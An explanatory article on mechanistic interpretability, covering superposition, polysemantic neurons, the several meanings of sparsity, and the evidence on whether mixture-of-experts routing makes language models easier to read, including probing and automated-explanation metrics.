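# Sparse, Wide Feed-Forward Layers and Monosemantic Features: The Evidence on Mixture-of-Experts Routing

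## Feed-forward layers, features and experts

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does from its weights and internal activity, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. The single neuron is the obvious unit to study in a language model, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One proposed remedy is to give each feed-forward layer, the part of the model where the neurons sit, many more neurons and let only a few of them act on any one word, so that each can have a single meaning. A layer that wide would ordinarily take too much computation to run. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) routing reduces the computation by dividing the layer into many small networks, called experts, and running only a few at a time. Developers adopted it for that reason. Whether it also makes models easier to interpret is a newer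 question, which *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes as open before offering an answer.

### From the residual stream to the neuron

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it carries a vector from layer to layer, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the *residual stream*. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens. Feed-forward layers work on one token's vector at a time. Neither kind overwrites the vector; each computes an update and adds it:

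$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything earlier layers have added. This vector has hundreds of components in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, built the feed-forward layer from two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Without the additive constants it is

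$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad \text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,h$$

The input matrix turns the $d$ components of $x$ into a longer list of $d_{\text{ff}}$ numbers. The function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately. In the original model it was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output matrix then converts the result back to $d$ components, which are added to the stream. A *neuron* is one component of $h$, and the *width* of the layer is the number of neurons, $d_{\text{ff}}$. The original model had $d = 512$ and a width of 2,048, or four neurons per stream dimension, and this ratio remained typical.

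It helps to write the same layer one neuron at a time:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_j \sigma(w_j \cdot x)\, u_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the $j$-th row of the input matrix and $u_j$ is the $j$-th column of the output matrix. Each neuron's activation measures how far the input points along $w_j$, and the neuron adds $u_j$ to the stream in proportion to this activation. Interpreting a neuron means identifying which inputs make its activation large and how $u_j$ affects the model's later computation. Neurons are distinct from the *output coordinates*, the $d$ components of the vector that the layer adds to the stream, because every neuron in the layer can contribute to each coordinate.

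A single component of $h$ can be meaningful because $\sigma$ acts on each component separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, adjust every matrix that touches it, and have the same model in different coordinates. This doesn't work for $h$, because ReLU gives a different result on a rotated vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a layer as having a privileged basis and mostly reserves the word "neuron" for the axes of that basis. It is therefore sensible to ask what a neuron stands for, though there may be no clean answer.

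Later models changed $\sigma$. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and Swish, which other papers call SiLU, multiplies $z$ by $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both come close to ReLU for large inputs of either sign, but a negative input gives a small negative number where ReLU gives exactly zero. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested layers in which each neuron has two input directions and multiplies the two results. With Swish on one branch, this is SwiGLU:

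$$h = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies component by component. The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. On held-out text the SwiGLU model reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636, against 1.677 for ReLU. He had no theory of why it helped and credited "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU has become a standard component of open models, among them Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. So in many of the models that anyone would now want to read, a neuron is a product of two measurements and is almost never exactly zero.

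### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A *feature* is a property of the input that a model represents and uses, for instance "this text is LaTeX". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three, and the one they have in mind when writing is roughly that a feature is any property to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron. Using that definition in an argument about wider layers comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the looser definition given first is safer.

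The usual hypothesis, which has a good deal of evidence behind it, is that each feature has a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the hypothesis holds that the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. A neuron is *monosemantic* if a feature's direction lies along its axis and no other feature uses that axis. A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated features.

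*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Seeing that neuron active therefore reveals very little about the input, and switching it off to change how the model handles Korean will also affect how it handles citations. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites 2020 work by Geva and colleagues in which the neurons of a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average, though that number depends on what counts as a single pattern.

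A leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not orthogonal. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but when $n$ is large it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. The drawback is *interference*, the error that arises when features with overlapping directions are active together.

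A small example shows the size of the error. Suppose five features lie in a plane, with directions 72 degrees apart, and each is read by projecting the activation vector onto its direction. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. A ReLU with a modest negative offset removes all four false readings. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, however, they read only 0.19 each, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. Superposition therefore works well only when features seldom occur together, which is why their rarity matters so much to the argument for wide layers.

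Superposition and polysemanticity can each occur without the other, although they are easy to confuse. A layer of two neurons can represent two features without superposition, since each feature can have its own dimension. But if the feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features. Conversely, the residual stream can hold more features than it has dimensions, even though it has no neurons in the strict sense. Extra width removes the need for superposition but does not by itself align features with neurons.

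### Experts and the router

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with $N$ feed-forward networks, called experts and written $E_1, \dots, E_N$. Each expert has its own matrices and, in current models, typically uses the SwiGLU form. A small network called the *router* picks the experts for each token. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) used such layers in recurrent language models in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, and researchers later used them in transformers.

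The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a matrix of its own, which gives one score per expert, $s = W_r x$. (The 2017 version also adds random noise to the scores, which helps to spread the tokens.) The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and does not compute the rest. A softmax turns the surviving scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts produce:

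$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}$$

where $T$ is the set of chosen experts. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, set $k = 1$ and took the softmax over all $N$ scores before the selection. With one expert the order matters: a softmax over a single surviving score is always 1, whatever the score, and the prediction error would then give training no gradient with which to improve the router.

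Routers tend to collapse if nothing prevents it. Shazeer and colleagues saw theirs settle on the same few experts, because the favoured experts trained faster and so won still more tokens. Developers counter this with a *load-balancing loss*, an extra term in the training objective. In the version of Fedus and colleagues it is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of the batch's tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives to expert $i$, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. Under perfectly even routing, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ equals $1/N$, and the term equals $\alpha$. If every token went to one expert with full probability, the term would be $N$ times larger, or 1.28 for a layer of 128 experts. Since $f_i$ comes from counting tokens and has no gradient, the term affects the router only through $P_i$, and its gradient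 is largest for the busiest experts. The formula doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so a router could satisfy it while sending each expert an arbitrary mixture of text.

This machinery was designed for efficiency. Shazeer and colleagues (2017) wanted to add parameters, and so give the model more capacity to absorb knowledge, without a matching rise in computation. In one series of models, they kept computation at about 8 million multiply-and-add operations per token, with four experts active, and raised the total number of experts. The largest model, with 4,096 experts, had a test perplexity 24% lower than models that used the same amount of computation. Fedus and colleagues also aimed to maximise the parameter count at constant computation, and report pre-training up to seven times faster on the same resources. Efficiency is also a reason to group neurons into experts. GPUs are much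 faster at arithmetic than at branching, so it is faster to switch large blocks on and off together. Shazeer and colleagues noted that experts tended to specialise by syntax and meaning, but no term in their training objective encouraged experts to be interpretable.

### Four quantities called sparsity

The word "sparse" does at least four jobs in this literature, and arguments about MoE models often slide from one to another.

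*Feature sparsity* is how rarely a feature occurs in the data. Elhage and colleagues define it as the probability that the feature is zero on a given input. If one token in a thousand belongs to Korean text, a Korean-text feature has a sparsity of 0.999 in a model of any architecture trained on that data.

*Activation sparsity* is the share of neurons whose activation is zero on a given token. *BitSparse* (2026) reports an average of 92.7% in Nemotron-H-8B, a model whose neurons use the square of ReLU. In a much smaller model with the same activation function, the share was about 50% at the start of training and rose quickly to 82%. The same measure would be near zero in a SwiGLU layer, which produces many small values but few exact zeros. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) therefore set the smallest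 activations to zero and record the highest share of zeros at which a model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy. This is a sensible substitute, but it measures how much sparsity the model can tolerate, and the unmodified model still uses those small values.

*Routing sparsity* is the number of experts used per token divided by the total number of experts, so a smaller ratio means sparser routing. Herbst and colleagues give 0.25 for Mixtral-8x7B and about 0.06 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) call the same ratio network sparsity in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*.

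*Weight sparsity* is the share of a model's weights that are exactly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Separately, they limited activations so that only one in four is non-zero. They warn in a footnote against confusing weight sparsity with MoE, whose weights are almost all non-zero.

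These quantities can differ greatly within one model. In Mixtral, the router skips three quarters of the experts on each token, so three quarters of the layer's neurons do nothing. Practically every neuron in the experts that do run takes a non-zero value, and almost none of the weights are zero. The model's design also has no effect on how rare Korean text is. Nemotron-H has no choice of experts in its feed-forward layers, but more than nine in ten of their neurons are at zero. An experiment that raises one of these quantities and finds cleaner neurons is evidence about that quantity, and applying the result to another requires a further argument.

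### Reading a finished model, or training a readable one

One common way to recover features leaves the model as it is. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers fit to the activations of a model after its training. Bricken and colleagues applied one to the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, rewriting each activation vector $x$ as a sum over a larger dictionary of directions $d_i$:

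$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b) + b_e\big)$$

The fitting minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$. The penalty drives most of the $f_i$ to zero on any one token. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries, and the one studied most closely had 4,096. They were fitted to 8 billion activation vectors. Each $d_i$ is a candidate feature and can point in any direction, along one neuron's axis or across hundreds of neurons.

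Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, object that the method takes a lot of computation and often misses some of a model's features. Gao and colleagues worry that the resulting explanations may partly reflect the abstraction the researcher chose, as well as the model's own mechanism.

An alternative is to train a model so that its own units are readable. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing activations to be sparse during training, and gave the approach up as non-viable. Gao and colleagues have since tried sparse weights, and Yang and colleagues an MoE model built for the purpose. Both groups report more readable units or circuits than ordinary models have. These findings do not flatly contradict each other. Bricken and colleagues deny that architecture can make a language model fully monosemantic, but a model could fall well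 short of that and still be much easier to read than the ones in use.

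## What counts as a unit with one meaning, and how it is measured

Whether one model is easier to interpret than another depends on which units researchers examine and how they score interpretability. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts anything that turns the network's input into a single number as a unit. Work on MoE models mainly uses four kinds: hidden neurons, output coordinates, SAE features and whole experts.

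A neuron and an output coordinate each give a number directly. For an SAE feature, the number comes from the second network that researchers fit to the model. An expert produces a vector, so researchers have to choose how to reduce it to a number. Herbst and colleagues multiply the length of the expert's output by its routing weight, $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2$. They argue that the routing weight alone would be a poor choice because the router can select an expert that adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

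Evidence that one kind of unit has a single meaning does not show that another kind does. If a thousand neurons each have one meaning and all add to the same output coordinate, that coordinate has a thousand meanings. An expert might have a recognisable function, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, even though its individual neurons have no clear meaning on their own. An SAE can recover features with one meaning each from a layer in which every neuron is polysemantic.

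### Orthogonal features on the wrong axes

Low superposition does not guarantee monosemantic neurons either, because perpendicular features can still lie at an angle to the neuron axes. With two neurons and an angle of 45 degrees, the feature directions are $f_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$ and $f_2 = (-0.71, 0.71)$. With the features at strengths $a$ and $b$, the activations are

$$h = a f_1 + b f_2 \approx \big(0.71(a-b),\; 0.71(a+b)\big)$$

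Projecting $h$ onto $f_1$ gives exactly $a$, and projecting it onto $f_2$ gives exactly $b$, however often the two features occur together, so the features do not interfere. Yet a value of 0.71 on the second neuron could mean that either feature is present. Intervening on a single neuron also changes the measured values of both features. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, and a researcher sets the second neuron to zero, the measured value of feature 1 drops to 0.5 and that of feature 2, which is absent, becomes −0.5.

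Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge this distinction and say that by "more monosemantic" they mean less superposition. They measure features per dimension, which would put this pair of neurons exactly at what they call the monosemantic limit. Their results therefore concern interference, and showing that neurons are readable would require evidence that the features line up with the axes.

There is some reason to expect hidden neurons to line up with individual features. ReLU cannot produce the −0.71 in this example, so when feature 2 is present alone, a ReLU layer would produce (0, 0.71), and both features would read 0.5. If the features pointed along the axes, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), ReLU would leave them intact. A function that acts on each component separately therefore makes some directions more convenient than others, and training can take advantage of that. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*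 (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) cautiously states that such a function makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful. The argument is weaker for SwiGLU, whose neurons can take large negative values, although SwiGLU also treats the axes differently from other directions.

No such function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream, so features have little reason to line up with them. One test is to rotate the vectors at random and check whether the new coordinates are harder to describe. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Mixture of Wide Experts* on the output coordinates of a dense model and a standard MoE model. The original coordinates were no easier to describe than the rotated ones in either model. This is compatible with Herbst and colleagues' finding that neurons inside MoE experts are cleaner than dense neurons, because the two groups measured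 different units.

### Probing with a few neurons

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's internal activity. In *k-sparse probing*, the classifier may use only $k$ neurons. Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The researcher first labels text for a feature, say whether each token belongs to French, and records every neuron's activation. One common way to choose the $k$ neurons is to compare each neuron's average activation with and without the feature:

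$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{present}] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{absent}]\,\big|$$

The $k$ neurons with the largest differences go into a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each. The researcher then tests the probe on text that played no part in the fitting. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that really have the feature, and recall is the share of tokens with the feature that the probe flags. The usual score combines them:

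$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Repeating this for larger $k$ shows how widely the feature is spread across neurons. Herbst and colleagues increase $k$ from 1 to 64, doubling it each time. If one neuron scores nearly as well as 64, the model has a neuron that tracks the feature closely. If the score is low at $k=1$ and rises as $k$ grows, the information is spread over several neurons.

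For example, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that respond to the phrase "social security" but mostly not to either word in other contexts. Each neuron also responds to many unrelated phrases, some of them more strongly. The sum of the three neurons' activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed, because the unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron.

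A score that rises with $k$ does not prove superposition, though. A model could represent a living female soccer player with three monosemantic neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A probe for the combination would fail at $k=1$ and succeed at $k=3$. Checking which neurons are active together can sometimes show whether superposition is the cause. If "athlete" is a union of neurons for separate sports, only one of them should respond to each athlete. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this check doesn't work for a true combination of features, like the soccer player.

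A high score at $k=1$ is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on which examples without the feature are in the dataset. If a dataset contrasts politicians' names with random tokens, a neuron for people in general will look like a politician neuron. The problem is worse for rare features. A neuron that responds to 98% of tokens with some feature and to 1% of all other tokens would have an $F_1$ of 0.98 on a test set with equal numbers of each. But if the feature occurs on one token in a thousand in ordinary text, only about 9% of the neuron's activations there would come from the feature. Gurnee and colleagues found a milder case in a neuron that scored above 0.95 for titles of scientific papers. Paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were section titles.

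Switching a neuron off gives separate evidence. When Gurnee and colleagues set a French-text neuron to zero in the smallest model, prediction error rose by 8% on average on French text and barely changed on other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the error on French by only 0.2%. They don't claim to have proved that even these neurons are monosemantic, because a random sample of text may miss a rare second meaning.

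### The best of many units

A high score can also come from searching many units. Suppose unit scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.10. The expected best score is about 0.82 among 1,000 units and about 0.89 among 10,000, even though the average score is the same in both groups.

The number of neurons searched matters when comparing MoE and dense models. Herbst and colleagues train probes on every layer, and in MoE models on every expert, and report the best result for each concept. They mostly match the models by active parameters. But a layer that runs one expert in sixteen for each token has sixteen times as many neurons as it uses, and the search covers all of them.

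How much of the advantage is spurious depends on why the scores vary. If the variation is only measurement noise, the top-scoring unit will fall back to about 0.50 on fresh text, so the remedy is to pick the unit on one set of examples and score it on another. If the variation is real, the unit will keep its high score on fresh text. The larger model then does contain a better neuron for that concept, which may be enough for someone looking for a particular feature, but its typical neuron may be no cleaner. Learning about the typical neuron requires comparing whole distributions of scores, or at least drawing equal numbers of units from each model.

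### Descriptions from language models

Probing only finds features that someone has thought to label, whereas *automated explanation* starts from the unit. A researcher collects passages on which the unit is highly active, and a language model writes a short description of what those passages have in common. A second model, or a separate call to the same one, then tests the description on other passages.

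*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways of scoring the test. In *simulation*, the model predicts the unit's activations from the description, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This takes a lot of compute. In *detection*, the model only has to pick out the passages that contain an activating token. In *fuzzing*, the researcher marks tokens in each passage, and the model judges whether the right tokens are marked.

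The results for ordinary neurons have been poor. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 found short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or under 2%.

High scores can also mislead, because a vague description can be correct about every example it is tested on. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to pets and is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the test uses only the three pictures that activate the neuron, "animal" scores as well as "pet". A better score divides the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description by the number that do either. Across all six pictures, "pet" then scores 1 and "animal" scores 0.5.

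They tested 18 scoring methods by randomly deleting half the labels of a correct concept and, in a second test, by adding extra labels. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five methods passed, including correlation and $F_1$. Scores based only on highly active inputs failed, as did the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one). Passing is a minimum requirement. The paper-title neuron had an excellent $F_1$, but the score was misleading because of how the test set had been sampled.

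Another control is to swap descriptions between units. Mankash and colleagues had a language model describe each output coordinate from its 20 strongest passages and rate how well the description fitted the next 20. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings averaged 0.63 for coordinates in the standard MoE model and 0.57 for those in the dense model. With a description taken from another coordinate, the averages were still 0.50 and 0.32. The MoE model's apparent lead thus came from descriptions that fitted many coordinates. Mankash and colleagues then use a specificity score that corrects for this.

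Swapping does not reveal meanings that appear only at weaker activations. In the smallest Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues studied a neuron that responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". Of its 20 strongest activations in ten billion tokens, 16 were on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". A description based on those passages would miss nearly everything else the neuron responds to, and testing it on the next-strongest passages might not expose the error. A fairer test would draw passages from the whole range of activations.

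### Scores from models that have learned nothing

If a score measures what a model has learned, it should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this by fitting SAEs to trained Pythia models, to copies with randomized weights, and to the models as they were before training. As a control, they replaced a trained model's token embeddings with random noise, drawn afresh each time a token occurred so that no token had a consistent representation.

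For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Smaller models showed a clearer gap, which fits the earlier result of Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess games in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

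The overlap probably occurs because words are already sparse and meaningful before any model processes them. A random network still gives the same word similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a feature for it, and "the word *serendipitous*" is an easy description to write and test. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in the random models. The trained models had therefore learned something different that the explanation score did not reflect.

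The result concerns SAE features, but experts may have the same problem. An untrained router is a fixed function of the token's vector, so it should tend to send a given word to the same experts. Those experts could look specialised before learning anything. Scoring an untrained copy of the same MoE model would show how much of an expert's score comes from this effect.

### How much one feature covers

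All these methods assume a boundary between one feature and another, but experiments with SAEs suggest that this boundary depends on the size of the dictionary. In an example of *feature splitting*, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for text in base64, a way of writing binary data as characters, that split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Each of the four features has a single describable meaning, so we cannot tell from the descriptions alone which dictionary has the right features.

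In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. They moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the effect on reconstruction error. Some entries reduced the error because they added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while others increased it because they duplicated information already there. The larger dictionaries therefore contained both new features and redivided versions of features in the smaller ones.

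Larger dictionaries can also combine features. If the data contain three colours and three shapes, six entries are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each description needs two active entries. With nine entries, one for every combination, each description needs only one active entry, such as "blue square", and a penalty on activity favours that solution. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues fitted a second SAE to the directions found by the first. It split an "Einstein" feature into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and should depend on the task, and they are unsure whether a uniquely correct set of features exists.

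Training a wide feed-forward layer with few active neurons could similarly favor giving "blue square" its own neuron. That neuron would be monosemantic by most tests, though it would represent a combination of simpler properties. Splitting can also distort a comparison based on a fixed list of concepts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might use one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and people shouting on the internet. A one-neuron probe for capital letters would then give the larger model a lower score, even if each of that model's neurons had a clearer meaning.

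## The argument that width and sparsity separate features

The case for wide, sparse layers is an argument about cost. If features share neurons because neurons are scarce, a layer with enough neurons should have no reason to make them share. As a list of premises, the argument runs:

1. A language model has use for more features than it has neurons.
2. Letting features share neurons therefore lowers its loss.
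3. A wider layer has room for one neuron per feature, which removes the need to share.
4. If only a few units are active on each token, the remaining overlaps cause little interference.
5. Given enough room, training finds the solution in which each feature has its own neuron.
6. Routing supplies a layer of this width and sparsity at an affordable price.

Elhage and colleagues sketched most of this in 2022. They reasoned that superposition makes a model behave like a much larger one, so removing it would greatly reduce performance if the number of neurons stayed fixed. But the real constraint is computation, and MoE models can add neurons without a proportional increase in computation because, for example, neurons for German don't need to run on French text. They concluded that "we should expect MoE models to have less superposition". Their own experiments used tiny networks without experts,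 so this was a prediction, and they did not claim that MoE was the right way forward.

In 2025, Yang and colleagues hypothesised that wide, sparse networks "minimize feature superposition", because width lets a model assign distinct neurons to specific features and sparse activation reduces interference. They used MoE to limit the computation such a network needs.

### The 2022 toy model

Support for the premise that sharing lowers the loss comes mainly from a network small enough to examine completely. Its input is a list of $n$ numbers, each standing for one feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then restore it:

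$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

The $i$-th column of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, and the same matrix reads the features back out. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for each feature's importance:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network represented only the five most important, in perpendicular directions. As features became rarer, pairs of less important features began to share a dimension, pointing in opposite directions. The most important features kept their own dimensions longest, but at high sparsity they shared too. In a smaller setup with five features and two dimensions, a network represented two features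 at 0% sparsity, four at 80% and all five at 90%, arranged in the pentagon used earlier to illustrate interference.

The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows how sharing a dimension can reduce the loss. Let $W = [1, -1]$ with no offset. If only feature 1 is present, at strength $x$, then $h = x$ and the outputs are $x$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x) = 0$, both correct. The network also reproduces feature 2 exactly when it is present alone. It makes a mistake only when both features are present, and each output is then wrong by the strength of the weaker feature. If the features are independent and each is present with probability $p$, the expected loss is $p^2/3$. The alternative is to give feature 1 the whole dimension and always output the average value for feature 2, which gives an expected loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Sharing has the lower loss when $p$ is below about 0.57, and at $p =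 0.01$ its loss is about 99 times smaller.

The ReLU is essential here because without it, feature 1 would produce an output of $-x$ for feature 2. Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, they found abrupt boundaries between ignoring a feature, giving it its own dimension and making it share one. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first. When the features were common, the more important one got the dimension and the other was ignored, while rare features usually shared it.

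This network has no activation function on $h$, so it has no neurons in the strict sense. Elhage and colleagues added an activation function in another experiment, with ten features and five neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became rarer, polysemantic neurons appeared, and some networks contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons.

### Collisions and interference

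The calculation above depends on how often two features occur together. Two independent features, each present on 1% of inputs, occur together on 0.01% of inputs. At least one is present on 1.99%, so both are present in about 0.5% of the cases in which either occurs. For features present on 0.1% of inputs, the figure is 0.05%, so sharing causes less interference as features get rarer.

These numbers depend heavily on the features being independent. If each feature is still present on 1% of inputs but half of its occurrences coincide with the other's, the two collide on a third of the inputs where either occurs. Accordingly, correlated features in the toy models usually had perpendicular directions when there was room, while features that never occurred together tended to interfere.

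A real token has many features at once, so the total interference matters as well as the rate of collisions. Suppose features have random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 Small's residual stream. The dot product of two random unit vectors averages zero and has a variance of about $1/768$. If $s$ features are active at strength 1, the reading of an absent feature is the sum of $s$ such terms, and its typical size is

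$$\sqrt{\frac{s}{768}}$$

With random feature directions, the noise in a reading has a standard deviation of 0.11 when $s = 10$ features are active and 0.36 when $s = 100$ are, while a feature that is present reads about 1. Suppose the model stores 100,000 features and counts any reading above 0.5 as present. If the noise is normally distributed, we should expect fewer than one false detection with ten active features and about 8,300 with a hundred. Training can find better directions than random ones, but not if too many features are active together.

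The $s$ in this formula counts active *features*, whereas the fourth premise is about active *neurons*. Limiting the number of active neurons does help separate features. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and represents each feature with ten of them, picked at random. About 99% of feature pairs then have no neuron in common, and with ten features present at most 1% of the neurons are active. But if the layer represents 100,000 features, each neuron helps represent about 100 of them. Activation would be very sparse and most pairs of features would not interfere, yet nearly every neuron would be highly polysemantic.

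Forcing activations to be sparse can also make a model drop features. Elhage and colleagues report that penalizing the hidden activations easily removes superposition from their toy models but raises their loss. They interpret the penalty as eliminating features below some threshold of importance. If so, the remaining neurons would be easier to interpret partly because the model represents fewer features.

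### Where extra width goes

The toy model assumes that features outnumber dimensions, so it is not evidence that they do in language models, but there are other good reasons to think so. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, whose names probably make up far less than one token in a million. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites researchers who found about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the true number was probably orders of magnitude higher. Any such count depends on how finely an SAE divides features, but there are clearly a great many rare, slightly useful ones.

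That supply is a problem for the premise that width removes the need for features to share dimensions. In the one-dimensional network above, features A and B share the only dimension, and each is present on 1% of inputs. If the network gains a second dimension, using it to separate A from B reduces the loss by $p^2/3$, or 0.00003. Using it for a feature C that the network has ignored reduces the loss by about 0.0033 if C is as common and important as A and B. Separating A from B is the better use only if C is more than a hundred times rarer or less important than A and B.

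Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as a general problem of dividing a limited resource. They define the *capacity* of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature's capacity is 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others and 0 if the model does not represent it. Each feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 0.4. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than its number of dimensions $D$, so more capacity for one feature leaves less for the others.

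At the lowest loss, every feature that shares a dimension must benefit equally from a little more capacity; otherwise, moving capacity between these features would lower the loss further. A feature gets a full dimension if its benefit stays above this common level all the way up to $C_i = 1$, and no capacity if its benefit starts below that level. Sharing occurs when capacity has diminishing returns, and Scherlis and colleagues find that feature rarity makes the returns diminish.

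They solve one case exactly, in which the network has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, and its neurons square their inputs. The rarity of the features enters through their kurtosis $k$, a measure of how much a variable's spread comes from occasional large values. For a feature that is present with probability $p$ and then uniform around zero, $k = 1.8/p$. If $k$ is 3 or less, no features share. Otherwise, feature $i$ shares when its importance $v_i$ lies in the range

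$$\frac{2\lambda}{k-1} < v_i < \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the cutoff at which the capacities add up to $D$. Features above the range get full dimensions and features below it get none. For features on 10% of inputs, the top of the range is 8.5 times the bottom; at 1% it is about 90 times the bottom. Rarer features therefore lead to sharing across a much wider range of importance.

The same solution shows what extra width does. Suppose that there are infinitely many features, each present on 1% of inputs, and that the $i$-th most important has an importance proportional to $1/i$. With 1,000 dimensions, about 220 features get a dimension each and about 19,500 share the other 780. With 2,000 dimensions, both groups of features double in size. About 99% of the represented features still share dimensions, because some of the added dimensions go to features that the smaller model did not represent.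 Elhage and colleagues saw something similar in a model with 400 equally important features, where doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned.

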